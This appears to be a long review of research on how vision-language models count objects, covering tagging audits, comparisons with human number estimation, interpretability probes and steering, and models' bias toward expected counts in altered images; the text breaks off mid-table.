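Gemini 3.7 Flash counted correctly on all 50 of the shared dot arrays but on only 52 of the 100 shared FSC-147 photographs. Set size alone can't explain the drop, since the dot arrays went up to 60. The model was exactly right only 70% of the time on photographs with 8 to 15 objects, 48% with 26 to 40, and 23% with 61 to 80.

Most of its errors were modest. With 61 to 80 objects, it was off by 5.5 on average, less than a tenth of the true count. That is accurate enough to estimate the number of birds in a flock, but not to check an inventory.

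Photographed objects overlap, vary in size and recede into the distance, and it isn't always obvious what counts as one object. The FSC-147 images are also small, 384 pixels high before enlargement. Jia and colleagues did not ask people to count the same photographs, so we can't tell how many of the misses come from errors in the annotators' counts, though some probably do.

The easier photographs show the same problem. They include ten images for each number of objects from 2 to 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro counted correctly in every image with 2, 3, 5, 8, 9 or 10 objects, but in only six of the ten with 7. A limit on how many items the model can count would not produce this pattern, so some photographs must be hard, or have doubtful labels, for reasons unrelated to the number of objects.

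### Auditing a count, tag by tag

A wrong total doesn't show whether a model skipped an object, counted one twice or counted something that isn't there. To separate these errors, Jia and colleagues had the models point at objects as they counted, as children do. The model writes a list of coordinates, and a simple program draws a numbered tag at each point and sends the image back with a prompt to check for missing or duplicate tags. The model can then add tags, start over or give its answer, with a limit of six steps. The program doesn't detect objects, so the model decides where every tag goes.

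The researchers know where each object is, so they can score the final tags as follows.

1. They pair tags with objects, one to one, keeping the total distance as small as possible. A tag can't pair with an object that is too far away. The limit is half the typical distance between neighboring objects, or 15 pixels if that is larger.
2. A tag with a partner is on target.
3. A tag without a partner is a duplicate if it lies within the limit of an object that already has a tag.
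4. A tag that is farther than the limit from every object is a phantom.
5. An object without a tag is an omission.

It follows that

number of tags − true count = duplicates + phantoms − omissions

so different errors can cancel. One photograph shows 46 logs. Gemini 3.1 Pro said 32 when asked for a number directly, then placed 46 tags over three rounds and answered 46. The audit found 44 tags on target, one duplicate, one phantom and two omissions. The answer was right, but the count behind it was not. In a simpler case, Flash-Lite put 24 tags on 25 apples, all on target, and answered 24.

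The next table gives errors per 100 objects for the dot arrays and FSC-147 photographs combined. It also shows the typical distance from an on-target tag to the center of its object, converted to pixels on an image 768 pixels wide, and how tagging changed accuracy on the shared dot arrays.

| Model | Distance from center | Omissions | Duplicates | Phantoms | Change in dot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
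| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1 px | 15 | 1 | 13 | −6 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 4 px | 28 | 4 | 21 | +14 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 px | 31 | 30 | 86 | −12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 px | 22 | 1 | 22 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9 px | 47 | 11 | 45 | −14 |
| Grok 4.5 | 23 px | 47 | 10 | 100 | −26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26 px | 78 | 8 | 55 | −10 |
| Grok 4.20 | 26 px | 69 | 3 | 53 | −16 |
| GPT-5 mini | 31 px | 79 | 2 | 32 | −30 |

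Duplicates are the rarest error in all nine models. Omissions are the most common in six of them and about level with phantoms in Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Grok 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-32B produce far more phantoms than omissions. The most common error also depends on whether one counts objects or runs. The researchers searched all the tagging runs and found clear examples of phantoms in 1,815 and of omissions in 529. This is probably because a few crowded images contribute many omissions each, while phantoms are spread over many images.

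Most errors by the four models at the bottom of the table are probably bad aim, so "omission" is a misleading name. The dots have a radius of 14 pixels, so a tag 26 pixels from the center misses the dot, even when it is close enough to count as on target. A tag slightly farther away counts as a phantom, and its object counts as an omission. Raising the distance limit by half cuts omissions from 69 to 53 per 100 objects for Grok 4.20 and from 78 to 67 for Claude Sonnet 5.

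When a model places its tags accurately, an object without a tag was usually skipped. On FSC-147, Flash-Lite left 38 of every 100 objects untagged and tagged only about 4 twice. According to research that Jia and colleagues cite, children who have learned to count also lose their place in large or messy sets, and they skip items more often than they count them twice.

### Does the model count from its tags?

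The audit is informative only if a model's answer depends on its tags, since a model could instead guess a total and then place that many tags. Jia and colleagues checked this by secretly deleting one correctly placed tag after the model's first round. Gemini 3.7 Flash retagged the object in 84% of runs and Flash-Lite in 57%, and their final answers usually matched the number of visible tags. GPT-5 mini restored the tag in only a third of runs. The researchers conclude that "the trace is the computation" for models that can point.

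That conclusion is too strong for Gemini 3.7 Flash. In another experiment, the models could place only one tag at a time and had to look at the image again after each. Gemini 3.7 Flash stopped early, leaving 68% of the dots untagged, but still gave the correct total for 85% of the arrays, so it must have reached those totals some other way. Tagging is a method the model can follow, but not necessarily the one it uses when it answers directly.

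GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.5 often gave a total that differed from their own number of tags, and Grok 4.5's two numbers matched only 37% of the time. Ignoring the tags may be sensible for a model that places them inaccurately. Across all the models, when the answer and the number of tags differed, the answer was closer to the true count 83% of the time. The mismatch may therefore not mean that these models fail to grasp that the last number of a count is the size of the set.

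### Counting in the opposite order

A counter that makes no mistakes gets the same total from left to right as from right to left. Jia and colleagues asked four models to tag the same 68 dot arrays in reading order, starting at the top left, and in reverse, starting at the bottom right. The order of the tags shows that the models broadly followed these instructions. Because a model can also give different answers to the same prompt, the researchers ran each order twice to see how much of the disagreement between the two orders came from this inconsistency.

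| Model | Same answer, same order | Same answer, opposite orders | Right in reading order | Right in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87% | 86% | 94% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 65% | 44% | 60% | 47% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 40% | 24% | 44% | 26% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65% | 13% | 28% | 15% |

Reversing the order had no real effect on Gemini 3.7 Flash but a large effect on the other three. This is partly because scanning backwards is harder, as the last two columns show. To remove that difficulty, the researchers turned each image upside down and asked for ordinary reading order, so the model scanned in the usual direction but reached the dots in reverse order. Flash-Lite was then as accurate as before, but its answers differed from those for the upright images about 10 percentage points more often than repeated runs alone would explain. For Qwen3-VL-8B the excess was 35 points.

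So the problem affects only some models, and it isn't confined to tagging. When Flash-Lite gave a number directly, it gave the same number for an image and its mirror image only 36% of the time. Its accuracy was about 25% on both versions, so accuracy alone would not have shown how often its answer changed.

### Why pointing rarely raised accuracy

On the shared images, tagging improved on a direct answer by clearly more than chance in only two of the 27 comparisons, even though pointing helps children count. Flash-Lite rose from 36% to 50% on dots, and Qwen3-VL-32B rose from 66% to 79% on photographs of 2 to 10 objects. Tagging clearly hurt four models on dots and made no reliable difference to any model on the crowded photographs.

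Poor aim explains much of this. Jia and colleagues write that the models that point imprecisely are exactly the ones that lose accuracy, which slightly overstates the pattern. Qwen3-VL-8B aims fairly well and clearly lost accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 5 aims badly and its loss was within the margin of error. Qwen3-VL-32B has a different problem, which is that it sometimes keeps generating evenly spaced coordinates across the image. On the full set of 272 dot arrays, tagging raised its exact accuracy from 61% to 68%, but its average error grew from 1.6 dots to 17.5.

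The models also often don't check their work. Flash-Lite went back to add or change tags in 17% of its runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47%. Prompting Flash-Lite to check its tags seems to have lowered its accuracy, which rose from 40% to 46% on a harder subset when that prompt was removed. When asked whether any object still lacked a tag, the model tended to estimate a new total instead of inspecting the image, and that total was usually wrong.

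Seeing the tags may not matter much either. Five models also listed coordinates that were never drawn on the image, and this blind listing did at least as well as tagging in 11 of 15 comparisons. Any benefit seems to come mainly from having to specify a location for each object. On photographs, though, drawn tags led to fewer phantoms. Flash-Lite produced 25 per 100 objects with drawn tags and 62 in its blind lists.

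Only Flash-Lite gained a working counting routine on dots. With tags, its R80 rose from 7 to 20, and its errors began to depend on layout in the way children's do. It counted 90% of near-regular arrays correctly, 79% of random ones and 71% of clustered ones. With direct answers the order reversed, to 51%, 58% and 67%. The advantage on near-regular arrays persisted on hexagonal grids and on grids with missing dots, where multiplying rows by columns fails, so multiplication does not explain it. The advantage disappeared on tilted grids, which suggests that it comes from an orderly path for the eye, or in this case for the list of coordinates.

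### How the errors compare with human estimates

Most current models do well compared with adults who see dots for a fifth of a second. The young adults Li and colleagues tested were nearly always right only up to three dots, while Qwen3-VL-8B, which does no hidden reasoning, stays above 80% accuracy up to six. But all the models do badly on larger sets compared with adults who have time to count. At the counting speed Li and colleagues measured, a person would take about a minute to count 150 dots.

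What matters for estimation is whether the errors grow as Weber's law predicts. Testolin, Hou and Zorzi (2024), in *Visual Enumeration is Challenging for Large-scale Generative AI*, tested this for models that are now old. For each number from 1 to 10, they took the average answer and the spread of the answers, then fitted a straight line to the logarithms:

log(spread) = α + β × log(average answer)

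Under Weber's law, the spread grows in proportion to the average, so the slope β is 1. GPT-4V's slopes were 0.98 for pictures of people and 1.07 for butterflies, both consistent with the law, but 0.73 for dots, where its errors grew more slowly than the law predicts. Gemini's errors showed no regular pattern for most kinds of object. BLIP-2, an open model from 2023, never produced a good fit. The researchers concluded that only the newest commercial systems showed signs of a number sense.

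Testolin and colleagues expanded the study in 2025, and an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored highest with 89% exact accuracy. They still concluded that these models cannot count at all, because none got past level four on the n-knower scale, but the scale has no higher level. A better comparison is their own ideal human observer, which would be exactly right about 62% of the time on sets of 1 to 10 and about 36% of the time on sets of 5 to 10. To average 89% overall, Qwen2.5-VL-72B must have been right on at least about 82% of the sets of 5 to 10. It was therefore more exact than human estimation, but it did not count reliably.

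People make similar errors whatever the objects are, and the older models differ from people most in this respect. For each kind of object, Testolin and colleagues tabulated how often a model gave each answer to each true number, then correlated the tables. The lowest correlation between any two tables was 0.04 for ViLT, a small model from 2021, 0.27 for BLIP-2 and 0.52 for LLaVA, but 0.85 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 0.87 for GPT-4V. LLaVA tended to overestimate people and underestimate butterflies. In the two most consistent models, only dots produced a systematic bias, with Qwen2.5-VL-72B answering too low and GPT-4V too high.

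*VisNumBench* (Weng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models released between late 2023 and early 2025 on 1,913 multiple-choice questions about quantity, length, angle, area and other magnitudes. Many of the questions require only a rough estimate. One asks for a reasonable estimate of the number of cubes in a picture, and the right answer is a range, 50 to 75. On the 343 questions about quantity, the best model scored 58% on synthetic images and 84% on photographs, while people scored 96% and 98%. Random guessing would give about 25%.

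All 17 models did better on photographs than on synthetic images. This seems to contradict the drop that Jia and colleagues found, but the two studies use photographs for different tests. Some of the photographs in *VisNumBench* show only a few pets or hot-air balloons, and the model picks from three or four options. *VisNumBench* also doesn't match the number of objects or the spacing of the options between its synthetic and real sets. Weng and colleagues call quantity the easiest of their topics, but that is true only for the photographs. Their results do show that models of that period had trouble with approximate number as well as exact number.

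### Two explanations for the limit

All nine models that Jia and colleagues tested share some of these failures. They count up to about four dots almost perfectly, but accuracy eventually falls as sets grow, and most wrong answers past that point are too low. They are also much less accurate on crowded photographs than on separate dots. The models differ in the set size at which accuracy falls, how well they aim and how counting order affects them, so a good explanation has to allow for a widespread limit that varies between models.

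In 2024 the limit looked much more uniform. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) tested four leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, on images of 1 to 20 simple objects. Accuracy was high up to five objects and dropped sharply from six onward, close to the limit for people who have no time to count. Text-to-image models had a similar limit when asked for a given number of objects.

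Campbell and colleagues attribute this to the binding problem, the difficulty of keeping track of which features belong to which object. A system that uses the same internal resources to represent "red" for every red object can generalize well, but it can mix objects up when it processes several at once. People under time pressure also make such mistakes, sometimes reporting a red square when shown a green square and a red circle. They avoid this by attending to one object at a time.

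The account predicts that accuracy should depend on the mix of features as well as the number of objects, and the results matched. Models counted best when every object had its own color and shape, worst when all were identical, and in between when only one feature varied. The mix of features also mattered in a search task. The models always detected a green circle among red ones, even with 50 distractors. When they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell steeply as more were added.

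Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on the 2024 study, argue instead in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* that the models' main weakness is that they can't examine an image step by step. The models' step-by-step processing happens in text, so it helps only when the text can single out each object. The researchers tested this with 1 to 8 irregular shapes that were either separate or overlapping by 60–80%, and either all one color or each a different color.

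People stayed accurate in all four conditions but took longer when the shapes overlapped. The models' accuracy dropped sharply in those conditions, and the longer people took on a condition, the worse the models did (correlation −0.97). Giving overlapping shapes different colors helped the models considerably but did not significantly help people. This fits the idea that a model can keep its place by writing "the blue one, the green one". Training models to reason raised accuracy to 99.7% on separate shapes of different colors but did not significantly change it on overlapping ones. OpenAI's o3, which could crop images, scored 100% on separate shapes but also did not improve on overlapping ones.

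Both accounts predict that variety helps, so that result doesn't favor either one. If variety helps by reducing interference inside the model, the benefit should remain when the model doesn't reason in words, but if it helps by giving the text something to refer to, the benefit should disappear. The two studies leave this unresolved because their counting prompts asked the models to describe the image before giving a number.

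In the dot experiments of Jia and colleagues, some images contain 8 to 40 circles, squares and triangles in six colors. Qwen3-VL-32B, which answers without hidden reasoning, counted correctly in 14 of 16 such images, although its accuracy on plain black dots is below 80% for counts of eight or more. This is some evidence for reduced interference, but it comes from one model and 16 images. Qwen3-VL-8B, which also answers without hidden reasoning, was right on only 6 of the 16.

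The best 2026 results fit neither account well in its original form. Identical black dots should cause the most interference, and a text can't distinguish them by color, yet Gemini 3.7 Flash counts 150 of them. It uses thousands of reasoning tokens to do this, which fits the view that working through items in sequence is what matters. It can also locate a dot to within about a pixel, so it could refer to each dot by position instead of color, although its hidden reasoning isn't available to confirm this. Budny and colleagues described the deficit as a fundamental limitation that persisted across architectures and prompts, but that no longer holds for separate items.

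Jia and colleagues did not test items that overlap heavily, the one condition in which neither reasoning training nor cropping had helped the models of 2025. Gemini 3.7 Flash was right on all 12 arrays in which the dots could touch, but touching dots are much easier to separate than shapes that cover most of one another.

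## At which stage of the model does counting fail?

To count the dots in an image, a model has to separate the items, represent how many there are, and turn that quantity into a number word. The first step fails if two neighboring dots blur together, or if the visual tokens carry no information about a dot. The second fails if the tokens carry information about every dot but the model doesn't combine it into a total. The third fails if the model represents the total internally but writes a different number.

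Researchers have looked inside the models, mostly in 2025 and 2026, to tell these failures apart. They broadly agree that the vision encoder represents the items separately in simple images and that most errors arise in the language model component, but they disagree about what goes wrong there.

### Stones on a Go board

Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, trained a tiny vision-language model from scratch, so they knew exactly which numbers its training covered. Its images show a Go board, a 19 × 19 grid with black and white stones, and the task is to count the black ones. Each stone is the size of one image patch, so it has its own visual token. The number of white stones varies, so the model can't work out the answer from the total number of stones.

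The language model component first learned to count a given letter in strings of 361 characters, with up to 99 occurrences. The whole model then learned to count stones on boards with up to 49 of them, while the text training up to 99 continued. Boards with 50 to 99 stones are therefore the critical test, because the model counts letters correctly in this range but no training image showed that many stones.

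The model counted letters perfectly up to 99 and stones perfectly up to 49, but it got every board with 50 or more stones wrong. Its wrong answers clustered at 49, the largest number in its image training, and at small numbers such as 5 and 6, rather than around the true count. Sometimes it gave no answer.

To check whether the encoder had lost the stones, the researchers trained a linear probe to decide, for each visual token, whether it contained a black stone. They added up the stones the probe found and called the sum the hidden number, *N*ₕ. They compared it with the true count, *N*ₜ, and the model's answer, *N*ₐ:

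vision gap = |*N*ₕ − *N*ₜ|

language gap = |*N*ₕ − *N*ₐ|

Suppose a board has 75 black stones, the probe finds all 75, and the model answers 49. The vision gap is 0 and the language gap is 26, so the error arose after the encoder. If the probe had found only 60 stones and the model had answered 60, the vision gap would be 15 and the language gap 0, so the error would have arisen in the encoder.

The researchers trained the probe only on boards with up to 49 stones, yet its vision gap stayed at about zero up to 120 stones. The language gap jumped at 50. To check that the model uses the tokens the probe identified, they also blocked its attention to between one and five of them on boards with up to 49 stones. If the model counts from these tokens, its answer should fall by exactly the number blocked. It did so almost every time when they blocked up to three, and about three-quarters of the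 time when they blocked five.

This is good evidence that the encoder isn't the problem on these boards, but the boards are very easy to encode. A black stone fills its patch, so a probe could probably find it in the raw pixels, however many other stones there are. Items that touch, overlap or span several tokens are much harder to separate, and Pang and colleagues acknowledge that such images could add perceptual errors.

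### Does the model form a total?

Pang and colleagues' probe finds single stones and the researchers add them up, so it can't show that the model itself represents 75. To test whether it does, they rely mainly on a comparison task, in which the model receives a board and a string of letters and has to say whether the two numbers are the same. Half of the pairs matched, and the training boards again had at most 49 stones. The model was right more than 70% of the time for 50 to 99 stones, although it couldn't name any of those numbers. Accuracy began to fall around the middle of that range, and from 100 stones it was no better than guessing.

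Pang and colleagues conclude that the model has a robust sense of magnitude. But all the stones are the same size, so the black area on the board is exactly proportional to the number of black stones, even when there are white stones too. The model could pass by matching longer runs of letters with blacker boards. It also wouldn't need an exact total to score about 70%, since a rough comparison would be enough if the unequal pairs differed by a lot.

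They also report that probes trained on boards with up to 49 stones score 100% at every layer of the tiny model when tested on boards with 50 to 99. A probe that had learned only the labels 0 to 49 could never output 75, so these probes must also detect individual stones. The result shows that the positions of the stones survive through the layers, but it doesn't show that the model adds them up.

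El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, looked for the count in the vector of the last input token, from which the model generates its answer. That token is text, so any information its vector contains about the count must have come from the visual tokens. They tested four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on synthetic images of one to nine objects. They trained one probe to predict the true count from this vector and another to predict the model's own answer, right or wrong.

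Most kinds of true-count probe scored above 80%. They were nearly perfect on Qwen3-VL-8B, while the model's own answers were right 67% to 92% of the time, depending on the image set. The true count also became readable in earlier layers than the model's answer did. El-Shangiti and colleagues infer that counting errors have at least two sources. Sometimes the correct count is present in the middle layers but doesn't reach the answer. In other cases, the vectors already support the wrong answer but still match the true count more closely.

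To examine the mismatch, they compared the directions that the two probes used within the same vectors. A similarity of 1 means both probes use the same directions, and 0 means the directions are unrelated. The more flexible probes scored close to 0, and the linear ones scored higher but still well below 1. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two flexible probes trained on identical labels could also find different directions in such a high-dimensional space. Their objects are also a fixed size, so total area grows with number here too.

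Image encoders retain some sensitivity to number after controlling for area, even without language training. In *Does Language Stabilize Quantity Representations in Vision Transformers?*, presented at the 2025 conference of the Cognitive Science Society, Rivière, Jones and colleagues compared four encoders trained only to classify images with five trained, like CLIP, to match images with text. They showed each encoder pairs of images with the same or different numbers of dots or rectangles, and measured the similarity between its summary vectors for the two images. After adjusting for area, they found that pairs with the same number were more similar than pairs with different numbers by 0.016, on a scale where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. The effect grew in later layers and was slightly stronger in the encoders trained with text.

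Language may therefore make an encoder more sensitive to number, but the text-trained encoders also learned from far more data, about 2 billion image-text pairs against 14 million images for the others. Rivière and colleagues argue that more data should also have made them more sensitive to area, and it did not. For rectangles, the image-only encoders were more sensitive to area. Whether language or data explains it, a difference of 0.016 is evidence of only coarse sensitivity to number, far from the precision needed to tell 22 dots from 23.

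*Counting Circuits* suggests that the total forms inside the language model component. It trained a classifier to predict the count from the average of only the visual tokens that covered objects. This removes most of the area cue, because the average doesn't depend on how many tokens there are. The classifier's accuracy started low and rose sharply between layers 15 and 23 of the language model. In a two-dimensional plot of the model's vectors for images of dots, one to four dots formed separate clusters, while the clusters for larger numbers increasingly overlapped. Such plots can distort distances, but this one fits a model that represents small totals exactly and larger ones only roughly. That conflicts with Pang and colleagues' claim that the full quantity is available and only the number word is missing.

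### How the count reaches the answer

*Counting Circuits* tests which vectors affect a model's answer by swapping them between two runs. The researchers made pairs of images that differed only in the number of dots, such as three and five. They ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the five-dot image and stored the model's vectors, then ran it on the three-dot image and replaced some vectors in one layer with the stored ones. If the answer changed from "3" to "5", those vectors carried the count at that layer.

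In 100 such pairs, the count depended on the visual tokens until about layer 15 of 28. After that, replacing the visual tokens had much less effect, and the count depended mostly on the last token of the prompt, whose influence peaked at layer 23. Replacing the user's instructions made almost no difference. The correct number began to appear among the model's ten most likely next words between layers 19 and 26, and became the most likely in the last two layers.

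The researchers repeated the test on individual attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. Only 43 of the model's 784 heads mattered noticeably for counting. One group, mostly in layers 18 to 24, moves information from the image into the text. Another, mostly in later layers, pays less attention to the image and collects the information that the earlier heads passed on. When the researchers translated the output of one late head directly into words, the top-ranked word was the correct number 77% of the time.

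Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B showed the same shift in influence from the visual tokens to the last prompt token. In LLaVA-1.5, the visual tokens lost their influence, but the last prompt token never gained it.

Pang and colleagues tested a full-size model, Qwen3-VL-32B, on 6 × 6 boards with up to 20 black stones, again with one stone per token. Accuracy fell steeply beyond five stones and approached zero by 15, while the vision gap averaged less than 0.1 stones. Probes found the stones with over 99% accuracy through the first 40 layers of the language model component and slightly less accurately after that. Pang and colleagues suggest that this late decline marks the shift from magnitude to number word. The handover could also explain the decline. If the count has already moved to the last prompt token by then, the visual tokens no longer have to hold the count, and a model that counts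 correctly might show the same decline.

The tiny model failed exactly where its training images stopped, whereas Qwen3-VL-32B failed on these boards even though its training almost certainly included many images with more than five objects. It also had a counting range of 7 on plain dots in the tests by Jia and colleagues, so the white stones or the boards' small size may have made the task harder.

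The prompt asked Qwen3-VL-32B to write a short check before its answer, such as row-by-row counts. No row can hold more than six stones, so an accurate check would have required only small numbers and addition. If the model followed the instruction, its errors seem to come more from trouble picking out the stones in each row than from trouble naming a large total. This fits Budny and colleagues' argument that models can't work through an image item by item.

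Pang and colleagues argue that models learn separate representations of number for images and for text, so a number learned in text doesn't transfer to images. As evidence, they identified the attention heads that each kind of counting needs in the tiny model and found no overlap in 74% of cases. But the language component of that model has only four heads. If each task depended on a single head chosen at random, the two heads would differ 75% of the time, so the 74% figure is weak evidence that the tasks are separate.

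### What happens when researchers intervene

If the model does contain the correct count, it should be possible to make the model output it. El-Shangiti and colleagues first tried adding a vector to the last token's internal state in InternVL2-1B, the smallest of their models. The vector pointed from the probe's direction for the model's wrong answer toward its direction for the true count. Accuracy rose from about 27% to 46% on images with mixed colors and shapes, and by 6 to 8 points on two other sets. Random vectors didn't help, and adding too large a vector in any direction lowered accuracy.

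This shows that the direction the probe found affects the answer, but not that the model had the correct count, since the researchers chose the vector using the true count. Even with that help, more than half of the answers were wrong.

They then tried a correction that doesn't need the true count when the model answers. A detector, trained on the model's internal vectors, flags answers that are probably wrong. The model is then shown its previous answer, told that the answer is "definitely wrong", and asked for the correct count. The table shows exact accuracy averaged over the four synthetic image sets.

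| Model | First answer | Second try for flagged answers | Second try for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 26.0% | 33.3% | 26.6% |
| InternVL2-4B | 39.3% | 47.5% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 68.7% | 69.7% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 82.3% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

The largest gain on any one set was 15.6 points, for InternVL2-4B. However, in every model except the smallest, asking again every time did about as well as asking again only when the detector raised a flag, so the detector mainly saves computation.

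The second tries can also help show whether a model had information about the count. Telling a model that its answer is wrong rules out one of the nine possible numbers, so guessing among the other eight would be right 12.5% of the time. InternVL2-1B corrected between 8% and 17% of its flagged errors, about what guessing would achieve. Qwen3-VL-8B corrected between 25% and 61%, so it probably had usable information that its first answers didn't reflect.

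*Counting Circuits* trained three models further on 8,000 simple images of dots and colored polygons, with one to ten items in each. It also pushed certain layers to attend to the objects and sharpened the attention of the heads it had identified as important.

| Model | Dots | Photorealistic images | PixMo-Count photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.1% → 89.2% | 73.5% → 84.8% | 58.8% → 64.2% |
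| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.2% → 95.4% | 88.8% → 91.2% | 58.8% → 67.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 24.1% → 75.3% | 54.3% → 60.1% | 31.9% → 32.6% |

The gains on dots are large partly because the training images were of the same kind. The gains are smaller on photographs, which are a better test. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary training on the labeled images accounted for just over half of the improvement on both photographic sets. The rest came from the measures aimed at particular layers and heads, which is some evidence that the researchers had found the right components.

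Pang and colleagues did not test their conclusion that more data alone will not solve the problem. Training the tiny model on boards with 50 to 99 stones might well have fixed its failure there. In *Counting Circuits*, training on one to ten dots raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 35% to 48% on 11 to 20 dots, and from 10% to 18% on 21 to 30 dots. The extra training helped with numbers it did not include, although most answers for these larger sets were still wrong.

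Redirecting attention without training has had much less success. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* changed how much weight the language model component gives to visual tokens while it generates an answer. The most targeted version used a separate program to outline the objects, then doubled the weight on the tokens that covered them and halved the weight on the background. The table shows exact accuracy on synthetic images with textured backgrounds and on photographs from FSC-147.

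| Change to attention | Qwen3-VL-8B, synthetic | Kimi-VL, synthetic | Qwen3-VL-8B, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 32% | 22% |
| Favor objects, early layers | 36% | 29% | 20% |
| Favor objects, middle layers | 10% | 24% | 12% |
| Favor objects, late layers | 35% | 30% | 26% |
| Double all visual tokens, every layer | 7% | 16% | 23% |
| Ignore everything but visual tokens, every layer | 0% | 2% | 0% |

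The paper calls object-focused changes in the early and late layers the most robust strategy, but they slightly lowered Kimi-VL's accuracy. The gain on photographs is also uncertain. The scores suggest a sample of about 50 images, so a rise from 22% to 26% would be two more correct answers. The researchers tried 18 different changes, so one of them could have produced a gain that small by chance.

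The damage from changing the middle layers is much larger than any of the gains. For some models, this fits the finding that the count leaves the visual tokens in those layers. But the same change hardly affected Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which stayed at 18% to 19%, even though *Counting Circuits* first traced the count leaving the visual tokens in that model.

The wording of the question changes accuracy. When the objects had textured surfaces, asking for the number of objects with a given pattern, color and shape, instead of just the number of objects, lowered Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy from 24% to 13%. On textured backgrounds, naming the color of the objects raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 9% to 17%. The vision encoder processes the image without the question, so its output is the same in both cases, and these differences must arise in the language model component.

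Another conflict is that variety among the objects helped the models tested by Campbell and colleagues but didn't help every model tested by El-Shangiti and colleagues. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 91% on identical objects, 79% when both color and shape varied and only 67% when shape alone varied. These drops are hard to explain if interference between similar objects is the main cause of errors.

### What probes can't show

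A model may not use the information that a probe can read from it, so blocking or swapping vectors gives better evidence than probing. But the Go-board study's strongest result of this kind comes from boards on which the model already counted perfectly, so it doesn't show what the model does with the tokens when it miscounts.

Probes also have an advantage over the model because they learn from labeled examples of the same kind of image they are tested on, and the model usually doesn't. When Qwen3-VL-8B received similar practice in *Counting Circuits*, its own accuracy on dots reached 95%. Part of the gap between a nearly perfect probe and the model's mediocre answers may therefore reflect the probe's extra practice rather than a failure inside the model.

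A third problem is that a probe may rely on something that is only correlated with the property of interest. The probes in *NumerosityVLM*, like most of the probes described here, could have read total area. Models make more mistakes on crowded images, so an error detector can likewise do well by recognizing crowded images. El-Shangiti and colleagues think this probably explains the high scores of the detectors they trained on the vision encoder. Their best results on the language model component also call for caution, because InternVL2-1B is wrong about 74% of the time. A detector that flagged every answer would have an F1 score of about 0.85, if the score treats errors as the class to find. The detectors on this model scored above 0.9.

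Simple images make these problems worse. According to *Counting Circuits*, this weakens the evidence in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting* (2025) that an incorrect mapping in the last layer causes counting errors.

Finally, probing requires access to a model's internal vectors, which companies don't provide for closed models. The largest model in these studies is Qwen3-VL-32B, and most have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Gemini 3.7 Flash reliably counts 150 separate dots. It may pass information from image to text better than the smaller models do, or it may avoid the problem by locating dots one at a time in its hidden reasoning. Experiments on small open models can't distinguish these possibilities.

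## Do models report what they see or what they expect?

There is no usual number of dots or Go stones in an image, so a model that miscounts them has failed at some step of counting. Pumas normally have four legs, so accuracy on ordinary photographs can't show whether a model counted the legs or recalled the number.

Researchers separate seeing from expecting by altering the image. They add a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, change nothing else and ask the same question. A model that counts the puma's legs will answer five, and one that relies on recall will answer four. Because researchers know the usual number in advance, they can also measure the bias rate, the share of answers that match that number instead of the image.

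### A fourth stripe and a fifth leg

*Vision Language Models are Biased* applied this method in 2025 to five leading models of the time: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The test has 464 images from seven domains, each at three sizes. The researchers first asked about unaltered pictures of the familiar subjects, and all five models scored 100%. On the test images the models averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers were the expected ones.

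| Domain | Example | Right | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Bird with three legs | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Logos | Adidas logo with four stripes | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags | US flag with 14 stripes | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess pieces | Starting position with one piece missing | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Game boards | Sudoku grid with ten rows | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4% | 43.5% |
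| Optical illusions | Unequal circles in an illusion famous for equal ones | 50.9% | 49.1% |

The researchers invented the patterned grids for the test, so the expected number comes from the neighboring cells rather than from training. The optical illusion questions are yes-or-no and don't involve counting. Half of the illusion images show the classic illusion unaltered, so a model that always gave the famous answer would score 50%. Average accuracy on the six counting domains is 11.4%.

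People also tend to report the number they expect when they see an image only briefly. In the same study, 78 people saw animals for between 0.2 and 2 seconds and then picked the number of legs from a list. At 0.2 seconds, they were correct for 50% of the altered animals and gave the usual number for 34%. At 2 seconds, they were correct for 94%, so the extra legs are easy enough to see.

CounterCount, which Alzahrani and colleagues first published in May 2026, covers more subjects, with 554 pairs of ordinary and altered images of 379 subjects, from giraffes to the Starbucks logo. Most of the counts are small. The majority human answer was right for almost all the images of both kinds, while the models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on ordinary images to 49.5% on altered ones. On altered images, 77% of the models' errors gave the subject's usual number, compared with about a third if they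 had guessed evenly among the three wrong options.

### Recalling or miscounting?

When a model gives the usual number, it may be recalling that number or miscounting. Most alterations in *Vision Language Models are Biased* change the number by one, so a model that skipped one of the puma's five legs would also give the usual answer of four. The tagging runs of Jia and colleagues showed that skipping is a common error.

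Several controls can help to tell the causes apart.

| Control | If an expectation overrides the image | If the model can't count the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Add a part to a familiar subject | Usual number | Often one too few, which may be the usual number |
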